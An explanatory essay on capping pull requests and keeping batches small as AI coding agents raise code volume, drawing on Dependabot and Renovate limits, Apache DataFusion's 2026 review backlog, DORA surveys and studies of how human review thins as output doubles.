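GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests* explains that the cap of five open pull requests keeps them manageable and easy to review. A team that turns on Dependabot in an old project might otherwise receive dozens on the first day. With the cap, the bot opens more only after the team has merged or closed some of the first five.

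Renovate can limit both the number of open pull requests and the number it opens per hour, and a single setting removes both limits. Krivtsov (2021) lowered the limit on open requests from 20 to 10 in the standard configuration that many projects start from, in *feat(preset)!: decrease prConcurrentLimit to 10*. The accompanying documentation says that a limit as low as three or five can be most efficient for many projects.

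A low limit can also hold up updates that a team has time to review. In January 2026, overbalance reported in *chore(renovate): disable hourly limit, increase concurrent PR limit* that Renovate's limits had kept some updates waiting for weeks, including one for the testing tool Playwright. The project removed the hourly limit so that the bot could open all its pull requests in one Monday run, and raised the cap on open requests from five to ten. A bot that runs for two hours a week and can open two requests an hour can open at most four a week, however fast the team merges them.

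Grouping reduces the number of requests by making each one larger. Suppose the shop combines 12 updates, each with a 5% chance of failing its tests. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A single failing update blocks the other 11 until a developer finds it, which takes at most four test runs if the developer tests half of the remaining updates each time. If the tests miss a fault and customers discover it, reverting the request undoes all 12 updates.

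Some libraries come in several packages that work only if their versions match. Updating these packages separately can break the program, so it makes sense to group their updates in one pull request. Small updates to tools that never reach customers can also be grouped. An update that may break existing code is better in its own pull request, where a failed test can be traced directly to it.

### Merging without a reviewer

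A project can also let software merge an update once its tests pass. This removes the reviewer's work but requires good tests. One developer in the survey by He and colleagues said that 99.99% of updates merged this way. GitHub had refused to build automatic merging into Dependabot because a malicious release could then spread without anyone looking at it. Some projects used other tools to merge updates automatically, and these handled about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests in that study.

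By 2026, about 14% of the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied had used GitHub's general auto-merge feature on at least one Dependabot request. The share of projects that merge updates automatically is probably higher, because the count leaves out other tools.

An example of the danger GitHub described occurred on 31 March 2026, when attackers used a stolen account to publish versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, that installed remote-control software on victims' computers. A project's tests check whether its own features still work, so they would probably pass even if a library contained such code.

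Dependabot's three-day delay is a partial answer, because it gives other people time to discover a malicious release first. Before GitHub made the delay standard, 135 of the projects in the study by Tanaka and colleagues had already set one up, most often of seven days. The researchers could identify the motive in 92 cases. Security played a part in 83 of them, and only six were purely about reducing the number of pull requests or maintenance work. Nearly half of the 92 were responses to a warning from an automatic checking tool, so the counts may reflect the tool's warnings as much as developers' own worries.

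### How long a request waits

A basic result in the study of queues, called Little's law, connects the number of open requests to how long each one waits. It applies to a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking over time:

*L = λW*

Here *L* is the average number of requests waiting, *λ* is the average number arriving each day, and *W* is the average wait in days. If a project has 500 open requests and 25 arrive each day, the average wait is 500 / 25 = 20 days. Because the queue is stable, maintainers must also merge or close 25 a day.

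If 30 pull requests arrive each day and maintainers still settle 25, the queue grows by five a day. After 40 days, a queue of 500 will have grown to 700, and a new request at the back will wait 28 days. The wait will keep growing until fewer requests arrive or maintainers settle more of them.

A cap doesn't directly change either number. Suppose 100 contributors each have 12 changes ready, and maintainers settle 25 a day in the order they arrive. Without a cap, all 1,200 pull requests join the queue at once. With a cap of three, each contributor submits three and adds another whenever maintainers settle one of theirs.

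| | No cap | Cap of three per contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Requests open on the first day | 1,200 | 300 |
| Wait for a newcomer who then submits one request | 48 days | 12 days |
| Time to settle the original 1,200 requests | 48 days | About 48 days |

The project's list of open pull requests is shorter, but contributors are still holding 900 of the changes. The cap mainly helps people who submit only one or two pull requests, since they no longer wait behind someone else's twelve. It saves reviewers work only if contributors decide that some of their changes aren't worth submitting. If each contributor dropped the weaker half, maintainers would finish reviewing in 24 days.

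### Apache DataFusion in 2026

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine that other programs use to search and analyse data. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

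In September, one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days. Lamb believes that most of the new requests came from short prompts to coding agents and that people had barely checked the results. This is an inference from the pace, but nobody can carefully check a change to an unfamiliar query engine every 15 minutes.

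Lamb used to feel that everyone who opened a pull request deserved a proper review, because learning the project well enough to write one showed commitment. With an agent, creating a pull request can now take less effort than reviewing it. A company knows its own programmers, but an open-source maintainer often can't tell whether a stranger will still be around next week.

After a discussion among contributors, the project set a limit of three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts, for each person without write access (permission to merge code). In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says the limit was a response to people submitting ten or more in a day. It makes contributors choose which changes matter most, and maintainers also learn something about contributors' priorities from those choices.

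Dependabot's cap and DataFusion's work in similar ways, but a delay can waste more of a person's work than of a bot's. When Dependabot reaches its limit, it waits and later proposes whatever version is newest, so little work is lost. A person's unsubmitted change may no longer fit once other people have altered the same code. Dependabot also exempts security fixes from its cap because they are urgent. DataFusion instead exempts trusted people, so a newcomer with three open requests would have to withdraw one, or turn it into a draft, to submit an urgent fix.

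A cap on the number of requests also works against a limit on their size. A contributor with six small fixes can get around the cap by putting two in each request, which makes the requests harder to review. And a contributor who follows the usual advice and splits a large feature into four parts can't have all four under review at once. A project with a cap therefore still needs to expect each request to contain one idea, and may need to count a series of related changes as one request.

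The backlog was still growing on 1 December, and Lamb didn't expect that to change. The cap may have slowed its growth, but nobody knows how many requests would have been open without it. The cap applies to each account separately, so 167 people with three requests each can fill a queue of 500, and the number of accounts was rising.

### Closing, testing and asking for changes

DataFusion's maintainers also started settling requests faster by closing more of them. A script finds accounts that submit unusually many requests and probably put little effort into each. Maintainers close a request from one of these accounts if its author ignores review comments or pastes in an agent's unedited reply. The project also asks agents not to open requests without meaningful human oversight. Agents may ignore this instruction, but it gives maintainers a clear reason to close their requests.

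The surge in pull requests had also overwhelmed the computers that run the project's tests. DataFusion shares this capacity with other Apache projects, and on some days tests took more than seven hours to start. The project moved the tests for outside contributions to each contributor's own copy of the code, where they use that person's GitHub allowance. The wait for tests on the main project fell back to minutes. Unlike the cap, this measure shifted a load entirely from the project to the contributors.

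Lamb also began to ask for changes much more often, including on pull requests that someone else had already approved. He had noticed that maintainers increasingly approved a pull request because a coding agent had approved it. One pull request had long code comments that obscured what it did. After Lamb asked the author to read the comments and explain the change in their own words, it shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

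Another request began with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests, and it was hard to see how the program's behaviour would change. After several revisions, the project merged it at 191 lines, with tests that showed the change clearly. Asking for a clearer version removed most of the original lines, whereas a rule against large changes might have led the contributor to split them into several requests. But it took several rounds of a maintainer's time, and Lamb can't give that much time to each of 500 requests.

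Small pull requests could also do damage in combination. Several authors sent patches to DataFusion's handling of subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for one kind of query, and each introduced bugs that produced wrong answers. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a general design. Neither a size limit nor a cap on open requests would have caught this, because the patches were small and came from different people.

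### Who gets reviewed first

When a project has more pull requests than anyone can review, the order of review matters as much as the total. Lamb used to review newcomers' pull requests first, because the project needed more programmers and helping beginners was a way to find them. By October, regular contributors were often waiting weeks for his reviews, and larger projects, such as improving how DataFusion combines data from several tables, were making less progress than he wanted.

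Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, requests that other contributors have already approved, and accounts over a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere. Users come first because they can tell whether a change is useful and have a reason to keep working on it until it's right.

These limits are hard on beginners. A student who wants to learn by fixing a small bug may have a new account with no record or approvals, and the quickest way to build a record is to have a first pull request reviewed. Lamb acknowledges this problem but trusts that motivated people will find a way. He also thinks beginners lose less than they once would have, because AI tools can now teach them faster than an overworked maintainer. That may be true of learning to program, but a project also needs new maintainers, and reviewing newcomers' work is one of the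 main ways to find them.

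## The DORA surveys on batch size and software delivery

After a change merges, some teams release it to users within minutes, while others collect dozens of changes and release them together. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), Google's research programme on software delivery, has long advised teams to work in small batches, and now recommends them as protection against problems that come with AI.

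DORA's newest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), links greater use of AI to faster delivery but also to more failures after release. It recommends small batches so that teams catch errors before users do. The report is mainly a guide to calculating whether AI tools pay for themselves, and these results come from DORA's 2025 survey. The year before that survey, DORA had linked AI to slower delivery and suggested that larger changes were the cause.

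### What DORA asks and measures

According to IT Revolution's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA grew out of research that Gene Kim, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble began in 2013, and Google Cloud acquired it in 2018. Its annual survey covers developers, managers and others who work with software. Nearly 3,000 people answered the survey for DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), and nearly 5,000 answered it for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* by DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025).

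Respondents describe the main application or service they work on. DORA uses their answers to score throughput (how quickly changes reach users) and stability (how rarely a release creates unplanned work).

| Measure | What it records | Score it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from saving a change in version control to releasing it | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases changes | Throughput |
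| Failed deployment recovery time | Time needed to recover from a failed release | Throughput |
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that fail for users and need a quick fix or a rollback | Stability |
| Rework rate | Unplanned releases made to fix a bug that users can see | Stability |

If an online shop releases 20 times in a month and two of those releases break the checkout, its change failure rate is 10%. A fault that the tests catch before release doesn't count.

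In 2024, DORA sorted respondents into four groups with similar answers:

| Group | Share of respondents | Releases | Change failure rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Several a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | 22% | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | 35% | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | 25% | Monthly to twice a year | 40% | A week to a month |

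The DORA surveys give mixed evidence for small batches. Teams that release more often presumably release less each time, and the elite group seems to support the practice, but the high group releases more often than the medium group and fails twice as often. DORA ranked the faster group higher, and acknowledges that whether speed or reliability matters more depends on the application.

### Why continuous delivery favours small batches

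Continuous delivery means keeping software ready to release at all times, usually by testing every change automatically and releasing it soon afterwards. Suppose an online shop instead releases 40 changes together at the end of the month, and the checkout stops working. Any of the 40 could be the cause, and the programmer may have written the faulty one four weeks earlier. To restore the checkout quickly, the shop has to roll back all 40 changes, including the 39 good ones. If it had released them one at a time, the latest change would be the likely cause, and the shop could roll back only that one.

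Small batches also let a team learn sooner whether a feature is useful. DORA's *Working in small batches* points out that a bad idea is easier to abandon before a team has spent months on it. DORA recommends splitting work into pieces that take between a few hours and a couple of days. A team can release parts of an unfinished feature behind a feature flag, or start with code that no page uses yet.

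A team might review 40 small changes separately and then combine them for testing or release, which delays the feedback again. DORA lists this as one of two common mistakes, along with not dividing the work finely enough.

In its advice, DORA defines batch size mostly by time and considers a batch too big if it takes longer than a week to complete and check. Time was a reasonable substitute for size when people typed the code. But an agent can write thousands of lines in an afternoon, so a team that uses one also needs to limit how much code people have to check. DORA also warns against huge AI-written pull requests and suggests that machine-written code may take more mental effort per line to review.

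Splitting a release into smaller ones also lowers the change failure rate, even if the code contains just as many faults. Suppose every 100 lines have a 2% chance of containing a fault that breaks the program. A release of 1,000 lines then has an 18% chance of failing (1 − 0.98^10). If the team divides it into ten equal releases, each has a 2% chance, so the change failure rate falls from 18% to 2%.

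Users benefit from faster recovery. A team that releases three times a day and fails 5% of the time has four or five failures a month. If each lasts under an hour, users lose less than five hours a month. A team that releases once a month and fails 40% of the time has fewer failures, but if each takes a week to repair, users lose almost three days a month on average.

### The best batch size depends on the fixed cost

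Small batches have a cost too, because every batch needs a description, a reviewer, a test run and a release. In *The Principles of Product Development Flow*, Donald Reinertsen weighs these fixed costs against the cost of holding work back. A simple version of the model gives the cost per line as:

*C = T/b + hb*

Here *b* is the number of lines in a batch, *T* is the fixed cost of handling one batch, and *h* sets how quickly the cost of delay rises as batches grow. Larger batches spread the fixed cost over more lines but delay feedback on each line.

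Suppose *T* is 30 minutes and *h* is 0.003. These values are only illustrative:

| Lines per batch | Fixed cost per line (minutes) | Delay cost per line (minutes) | Total per line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

The total is lowest where the two costs are equal, at *b* = √(*T*/*h*), or 100 lines in this example. Batches of 25 lines and batches of 400 lines have the same higher total. In this model, making batches smaller helps only when they are above the best size, although the unsigned notes *Small Batches Tighten Feedback Loops* say that Reinertsen's work proves the benefits of smaller batches.

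The exact limit also seems to matter little, since the cost in the table stays within 25% of the minimum anywhere between 50 and 200 lines. Reducing the fixed cost would help a team more than choosing between a limit of 100 and 150 lines.

If automation cuts the fixed time per batch from 30 minutes to 7.5, the best batch size falls to 50 lines and the time per line to 0.30 minutes. Most of this saving comes from the automation itself, since a team that still used 100-line batches would spend 0.375 minutes per line. But a team that adopted a 50-line limit before automating anything would see its time per line rise from 0.60 minutes to 0.75. DORA describes the same relationship without the formula, explaining that teams used to release months of work at once because each handover between developers, testers and operations staff took so much effort, and that continuous delivery makes small batches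 practical.

AI can raise or lower the best batch size. If an agent writes code twice as fast, finished lines spend half as long waiting for the rest of their batch. If that waiting were the whole cost of delay, *h* would halve and the best size would rise to 141 lines. An agent that runs the tests and prepares the release would lower the fixed cost and make smaller batches worthwhile. But faster writing doesn't make a large change easier to understand or repair. If most of the delay comes from that work, a team that lets batches grow with writing speed will underestimate the cost.

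The model's most serious omission is the limit on reviewers' time. Suppose a team produces 3,000 lines a day, and 10 of the 30 fixed minutes per batch go to a reviewer opening the change and learning what it is for. Batches of 100 lines then take five hours of reviewers' time a day before anyone reads the code. Batches of 50 take ten hours, and batches of 200 take two and a half. If reviewers don't have that time, changes queue, as they did at DataFusion.

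The model also assumes that batches are independent, although one may have to wait for another or conflict with it, as with the two voucher edits. It counts a line of a mechanical rename the same as a line of locking code.

### The 2024 result and DORA's explanation

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. It described the effect on throughput as small but probably negative. The percentages are changes in scores that DORA calculated from survey answers, so the second figure doesn't mean that 7.2% more releases failed. DORA has since published many corrections to its 2024 report, but none changes these estimates.

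The same increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.5% better documentation, 3.4% better code and 3.1% faster code review. In earlier surveys, improvements like these had been associated with better delivery, so the result surprised DORA. DORA suggested that AI had led people to forget the importance of small batches. Since developers could now produce much more code in the same time, DORA thought it "possible, even likely, that changelists are growing in size".

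This explanation was a hypothesis. To test it, DORA would have had to check whether people who used more AI made larger changes, and whether the size of those changes accounted for the lower stability. DORA says that in 2024 it spent less time on whether one factor works through another and concentrated on estimating overall effects.

Faster code review is also hard to reconcile with larger changes, which should take longer to review. DORA considered whether people were reviewing faster because they trusted AI too much. Careless review would let more faults through in batches of any size, so it could explain the lower stability on its own. The estimates don't separate the effects of larger changes from those of weaker review, and both may have contributed.

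In the same report, DORA also linked internal developer platforms, the shared tools a company provides for its programmers, to 8% lower throughput and 14% lower stability. Those figures compare people who use a platform with people who don't, so they aren't on the same scale as the AI estimates. Still, readers should be cautious about explanations specific to AI, because a decline in both scores is not unique to it.

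Others soon repeated the hypothesis with less uncertainty. InfoQ (2024) quoted Laura Tacho of DX, a company that measures developer productivity, as saying that AI is risky because batch size "seems to increase", not because the code is bad. She was cautious about whether batch size increases, but she presented larger batches as the reason for the risk. InfoQ also described the 1.5% and 7.2% as drops in places that had adopted AI, but they are estimates for each 25% increase in adoption.

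### What changed in 2025

In the 2025 survey, people who used more AI reported higher throughput, reversing the earlier result, but they still reported more instability. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, writes in *DORA 2025* that better throughput often came with lower stability, and told TechTarget that the improvements were not huge.

DORA also now expresses effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. Its chart of ten outcomes ends at 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a team from the middle of the range to about the 58th percentile, so all the effects are modest. The effect on instability was the second largest, after the effect on individual effectiveness, which is people's sense of how productive and useful they are at work.

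Because the scale changed, one year's effect can't be subtracted from the other's. DORA also relies on separate surveys and does not follow the same teams over time. Throughput may have improved because the tools got better or people learned to use them, but a different mix of respondents could also have contributed. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) criticised DORA's newer charts and groupings for making changes over time hard to track.

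DORA reports that AI has a stronger positive association with product performance in teams that work in small batches. AI's association with friction, meaning obstacles and unnecessary manual work, is neutral overall but favourable for these teams. To make this comparison, DORA must have measured batch size in some way, which went beyond the 2024 hypothesis.

DORA calls small batches a critical countermeasure to the instability that comes with AI, but the two survey results it cites support other benefits. They don't show that teams with small batches avoided the rise in failures. The advice is still sensible given the arguments from continuous delivery.

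According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, both outcomes are also measured by respondents' opinions. Respondents rated product performance by how well their application does what it should, how reliable it is and how easy it is to use. They also rated how much friction had hindered their work in the past three months. A team that likes its way of working may give favourable answers to both.

### The price of instability in the 2026 report

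DORA expects the instability to be temporary. Its 2026 report describes a dip in performance while people learn new tools, check AI-written code and adapt their tests and approvals to handle more of it. The report calls the extra checking a "verification tax". A temporary dip is plausible, but higher AI use was associated with lower stability in both the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Following individual teams for several years would show whether they recover.

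The report includes a worked example of what instability might cost. A company makes 50 releases a year, 5% of them fail, and each failure takes four hours to repair at $100,000 an hour, so failures cost $1 million a year. With AI, the company makes 56 releases and 6% fail, which raises the cost to $1.344 million.

Releasing more often at the old failure rate accounts for $120,000 of the extra $344,000, and the higher failure rate accounts for the other $224,000. DORA says elsewhere that smaller changes are easier to recover from. If smaller changes cut the repair time in this example from four hours to three, the yearly cost would fall to $1.008 million, almost what it was before AI. Faster recovery could offset nearly all the cost of the added instability, even if small batches prevented no failures.

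The inputs are assumptions that each company should replace with its own. In DORA's example, the developer time that AI saves is worth $11 million, which makes the failures look minor. A company whose systems must not fail, such as a hospital supplier, could reach a very different answer.

### How far the surveys support a size limit

Respondents may not know the figures DORA asks about. In 2024, 29% were developers, 23% were managers and 9% were senior executives. An executive may have only a rough idea of how many releases in the past six months were unplanned repairs. DORA recruited people mainly through blog posts, emails and social media, and added a paid or invited panel to reach groups that seldom respond. It found no major differences between its respondents and those of a much larger survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but people who volunteer for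 either survey may differ from developers who ignore surveys.

DORA also compares one person's use of AI with the performance of a whole application. It assumes that people who use AI heavily tend to work in teams that do the same. That is probably true on average, but a heavy user may work on an application that 50 colleagues maintain without AI.

The surveys don't establish causation. DORA acknowledges that its 2024 research was not an experiment and did not follow the same people over time. A team with an urgent deadline might use more AI and release less carefully, and a team with many bugs might turn to AI for help. DORA adjusts its estimates for other factors it considers relevant, but it can't adjust for factors it didn't measure.

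Data from tools avoid some of these problems, but they don't fully match the 2025 survey answers. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), which uses data from more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026, reports that code was passing its checks more often again but most teams were shipping no faster. A failed check is not the same as a failed release, however, and the newsletter belongs to CircleCI, which sells the testing service that produced the data.

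DORA recommends that organisations treat its findings as hypotheses and test them. For a few months, a team that uses agents could record the number of lines, the reviewer's time and any failures for each release. It could then cap release size in some projects, chosen at random. To learn whether the cap prevents failures, it would need to compare failures per 1,000 lines as well as per release, since smaller releases would have fewer failures each even if the cap prevented none.

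## A company that doubled its pull requests with AI

DORA's surveys depend on what people remember and think about their work. One company's records show more directly what happens to review when developers produce far more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged by using AI.

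The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

### Comparing each developer before and after AI

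A before-and-after count can't show how much of the increase came from AI, because AI models improved during those months and the target put pressure on everyone. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after that person started using AI tools with the change in coworkers' output over the same months.

Suppose Ana starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Ben doesn't use AI but goes from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. If Ana's count would also have risen 10% without AI, then AI increased it by about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18).

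The method depends on that "if". Developers' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But Ana may also have changed other habits in September, such as working longer hours, and the method would count the result as an effect of AI. The comparison group also wasn't entirely free of AI. About a third of the 113 developers whom the study counted as never using it had at least one pull request with the company's AI label, which probably makes AI's effect look smaller than it was.

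The estimates vary widely:

| What the estimate measures | Pull requests compared with before |
|---|---|
| Simple count per active developer, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| Developers nine months after starting to use AI | 1.99 times |
| Effect of AI at April 2026 levels of use, main estimate | 1.46 times |
| Average effect over all months after starting, by five methods | 1.14 to 1.45 times |
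| Immediate jump on starting to use AI | About 1.12 times |

Most of the main estimate comes from a gain that grew with developers' AI use. Productive developers also generate more AI-written code, so part of that link may come from productivity raising AI use. The two strictest methods compare AI users only with people who hadn't yet started. They give increases of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that builds over time.

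The company clearly doubled its output per developer, and AI very probably contributed, but the study can't establish exactly how much. That uncertainty matters less for review than for a manager deciding whether to buy the tools, because the company's reviewers had to handle the extra changes whatever caused them.

Other companies may see smaller gains. This company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its average monthly spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. It also had many new codebases. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, while the increase in older ones was 12% and could have been due to chance.

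### More changes, and larger ones

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, even though a target that counts pull requests gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on slightly more days, but this explained at most a fifth of the gain.

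These checks are good evidence against deliberate splitting, but they don't show that the company got twice as much useful software. The number of files per pull request hardly changed while the number of lines grew, so AI may have used more lines for the same job.

Even after this growth, the median change was 61 lines, below the 100 that Google considers usually reasonable. The average developer's share of pull requests with 500 lines or more rose from 10% to 14%, so a 500-line limit would have affected about one in seven. Splitting those changes would have increased the number of pull requests waiting for review, which was the main problem.

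Other companies report larger changes. At the software company Salesforce, the amount of code rose by about 30%, and pull requests regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines, according to Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews*.

Faros sells software for tracking engineering work and has data from many firms. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 2025 results for more than 10,000 developers. As teams went from low to high AI use, they merged 98% more pull requests, the average size of a pull request rose by 154% and review took 91% longer. Faros compared each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use, so the figures also reflect anything else that changed between those quarters. It reported only statistically significant correlations, which leaves out measures that AI use didn't appear to affect.

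Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers, shows much smaller increases of 16.2% in merged pull requests per developer and 51.3% in average size. Faros warns against treating the difference as a trend, because the two reports cover different groups. In the later report, Faros also says that 31.3% more pull requests merge without any review. This is hard to interpret without the starting share, because it could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 40% to 53%.

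### Where the extra reviews went

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, because output per developer doubled and the number of active developers grew by a factor of about 1.5. The number of reviewers also grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about as many reviewers per author as before, but each author sent them twice as many pull requests.

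He and colleagues separate reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals, in which a person approved the change without writing anything. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share with only silent approval stayed near half. Applying these shares to the rise in volume shows what happened to the number of reviews. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were 310 at the end:

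| Review by a person | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on fell by almost half. But the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold. AI wrote most of the code by then, so some of these changes may have merged without anyone, including the author, reading them in full.

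Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. Towards the end, the company began letting software approve some changes after an AI review. He and colleagues conclude that automated review partly replaced human review.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review and quickly approved the rest.

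Waiting times show the same pattern. Before volume rose sharply, 90% of the merged pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. It fell because more changes bypassed the queue for human comments, which was still slower than before.

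Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written changes in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written with AI were as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-written pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The loss of commented review across the company is therefore easier to explain by the higher volume of pull requests than by blind trust in AI.

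### What keeping the old standard would have cost

The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose to about 1.7 times its original level (3.1 × 0.21 / 0.39). If the company had limited its volume to keep such comments on 39% of pull requests, with no extra effort from reviewers, it could have handled only about 1.7 times its original volume instead of 3.1 times. This rough calculation from the study's figures is an illustration, not a result of the study.

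Most of the growth to 1.7 times the old volume would have come from having more developers. With 1.5 times as many people, each developer could have submitted about 13% more than before, not twice as much. To keep the old standard despite the doubling, reviewers would have had to comment on 86% more pull requests than they did, or 121 for every 65.

The calculation assumes that a commented review takes the same effort in both periods. Changes had become longer, so the real limit might have been lower than 1.7. But silent approvals also take some time, and reviewers could have spent part of that time on fuller reviews of fewer changes.

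The calculation also uses written comments as a sign of careful review, though they aren't always one. If an AI reviewer has already pointed out a faulty condition and the author has fixed it, a colleague may read the whole change carefully and have nothing to add. Someone else may write "nice work" after reading ten lines. A fall in comments this large probably means people examined less of the code, but we can't tell from it how much less.

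The company might still consider the trade worthwhile, especially if its automated reviewers find most serious faults, but the study didn't measure how many they found. It recommends that companies set targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. It also recommends deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, as companies that approve changes by risk level do, rather than leaving the choice to busy reviewers.

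### What the revert rate misses

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, and the share didn't rise when individual developers started using AI. If weaker review had let many more serious faults through, that share might have risen. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The number of faults can grow even when the share of pull requests that are reverted stays stable. In the model, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer has 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. A team that once had 20 reverts among 1,000 pull requests would now have 28 among 1,800. The share would fall from 2% to 1.6%, but the team would have eight more failures to deal with.

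The measure also counts a revert under the developer who wrote it, not the one whose change it undid. If Ana's change breaks the checkout and Ben reverts it, the revert counts among Ben's pull requests. The result for individual developers therefore doesn't show how often colleagues had to undo a developer's work.

Many faults never lead to a revert. In the earlier free-delivery example, a programmer would correct the faulty condition with a one-line change, which counts as a bug fix, and leave the rest of the feature in place. Bug fixes were the fastest-growing kind of pull request, rising to 2.6 times the earlier number per developer, but the study had no records that could show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. Other faults stay hidden for months, and code that works but is hard to understand causes no failure that would prompt a revert.

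He and colleagues looked for some of these missing faults by checking whether developers opened a bug fix in the same codebase within a week of a change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to do so after AI-written changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix involved the same files as the earlier change.

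### Why reviewers approve without comment

Reviewers might also comment less because they grow used to AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews written over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in popular open-source projects. The study split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

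Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Across all the reviews, comments on particular lines averaged 1.01 per review in the tenth whose reviewers had the least experience with agents and 0.79 in the tenth whose reviewers had the most, or 22% fewer. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The pull requests hardly changed in size, and approval of pull requests by people fell in the same projects.

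Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code was reliable, been overloaded, or begun to approve out of habit. The researchers favour habit combined with growing workload, because the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But an approval normally comes with fewer comments than a request for changes, so reviewers who approved more would comment less under any of the three explanations. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. All four main agents were updated during the period, and the study did not measure the quality of their code.

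In a different set of open-source data, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same share as for pull requests by people. Both findings can be true, since people may review more changes but review each one more lightly.

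Such results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. When a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and approves it, a human has reviewed the change but a second person hasn't. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on how the researcher classifies this developer.

To understand the causes, Agarwal and colleagues also used a language model to analyse a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about AI and code review. The writers commonly said that reviewers with a heavy load skim to get through the queue, and that after weeks of this they become tired and less willing to review carefully. Both effects, they said, lead to approvals without real scrutiny. These are opinions, some perhaps written by AI, and the researchers present them as claims to test.

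The company's figures fit the load explanation best. Pull requests per reviewer doubled while commented reviews per reviewer stayed level, and silent approvals made up much of the difference. Habit may also have contributed. Rotating reviewers, which Yu and colleagues suggest, could interrupt a habit but wouldn't give anyone more time.

### What reviewers find difficult and what they say helps

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and received 2,590 responses to a survey in July and August 2026. Three of the researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the work as an intern there.

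Among those who answered the question about size, 47% said they encountered overly large changes at least half the time. Sixty percent said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. Keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Many also felt more pressure to review quickly. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%.

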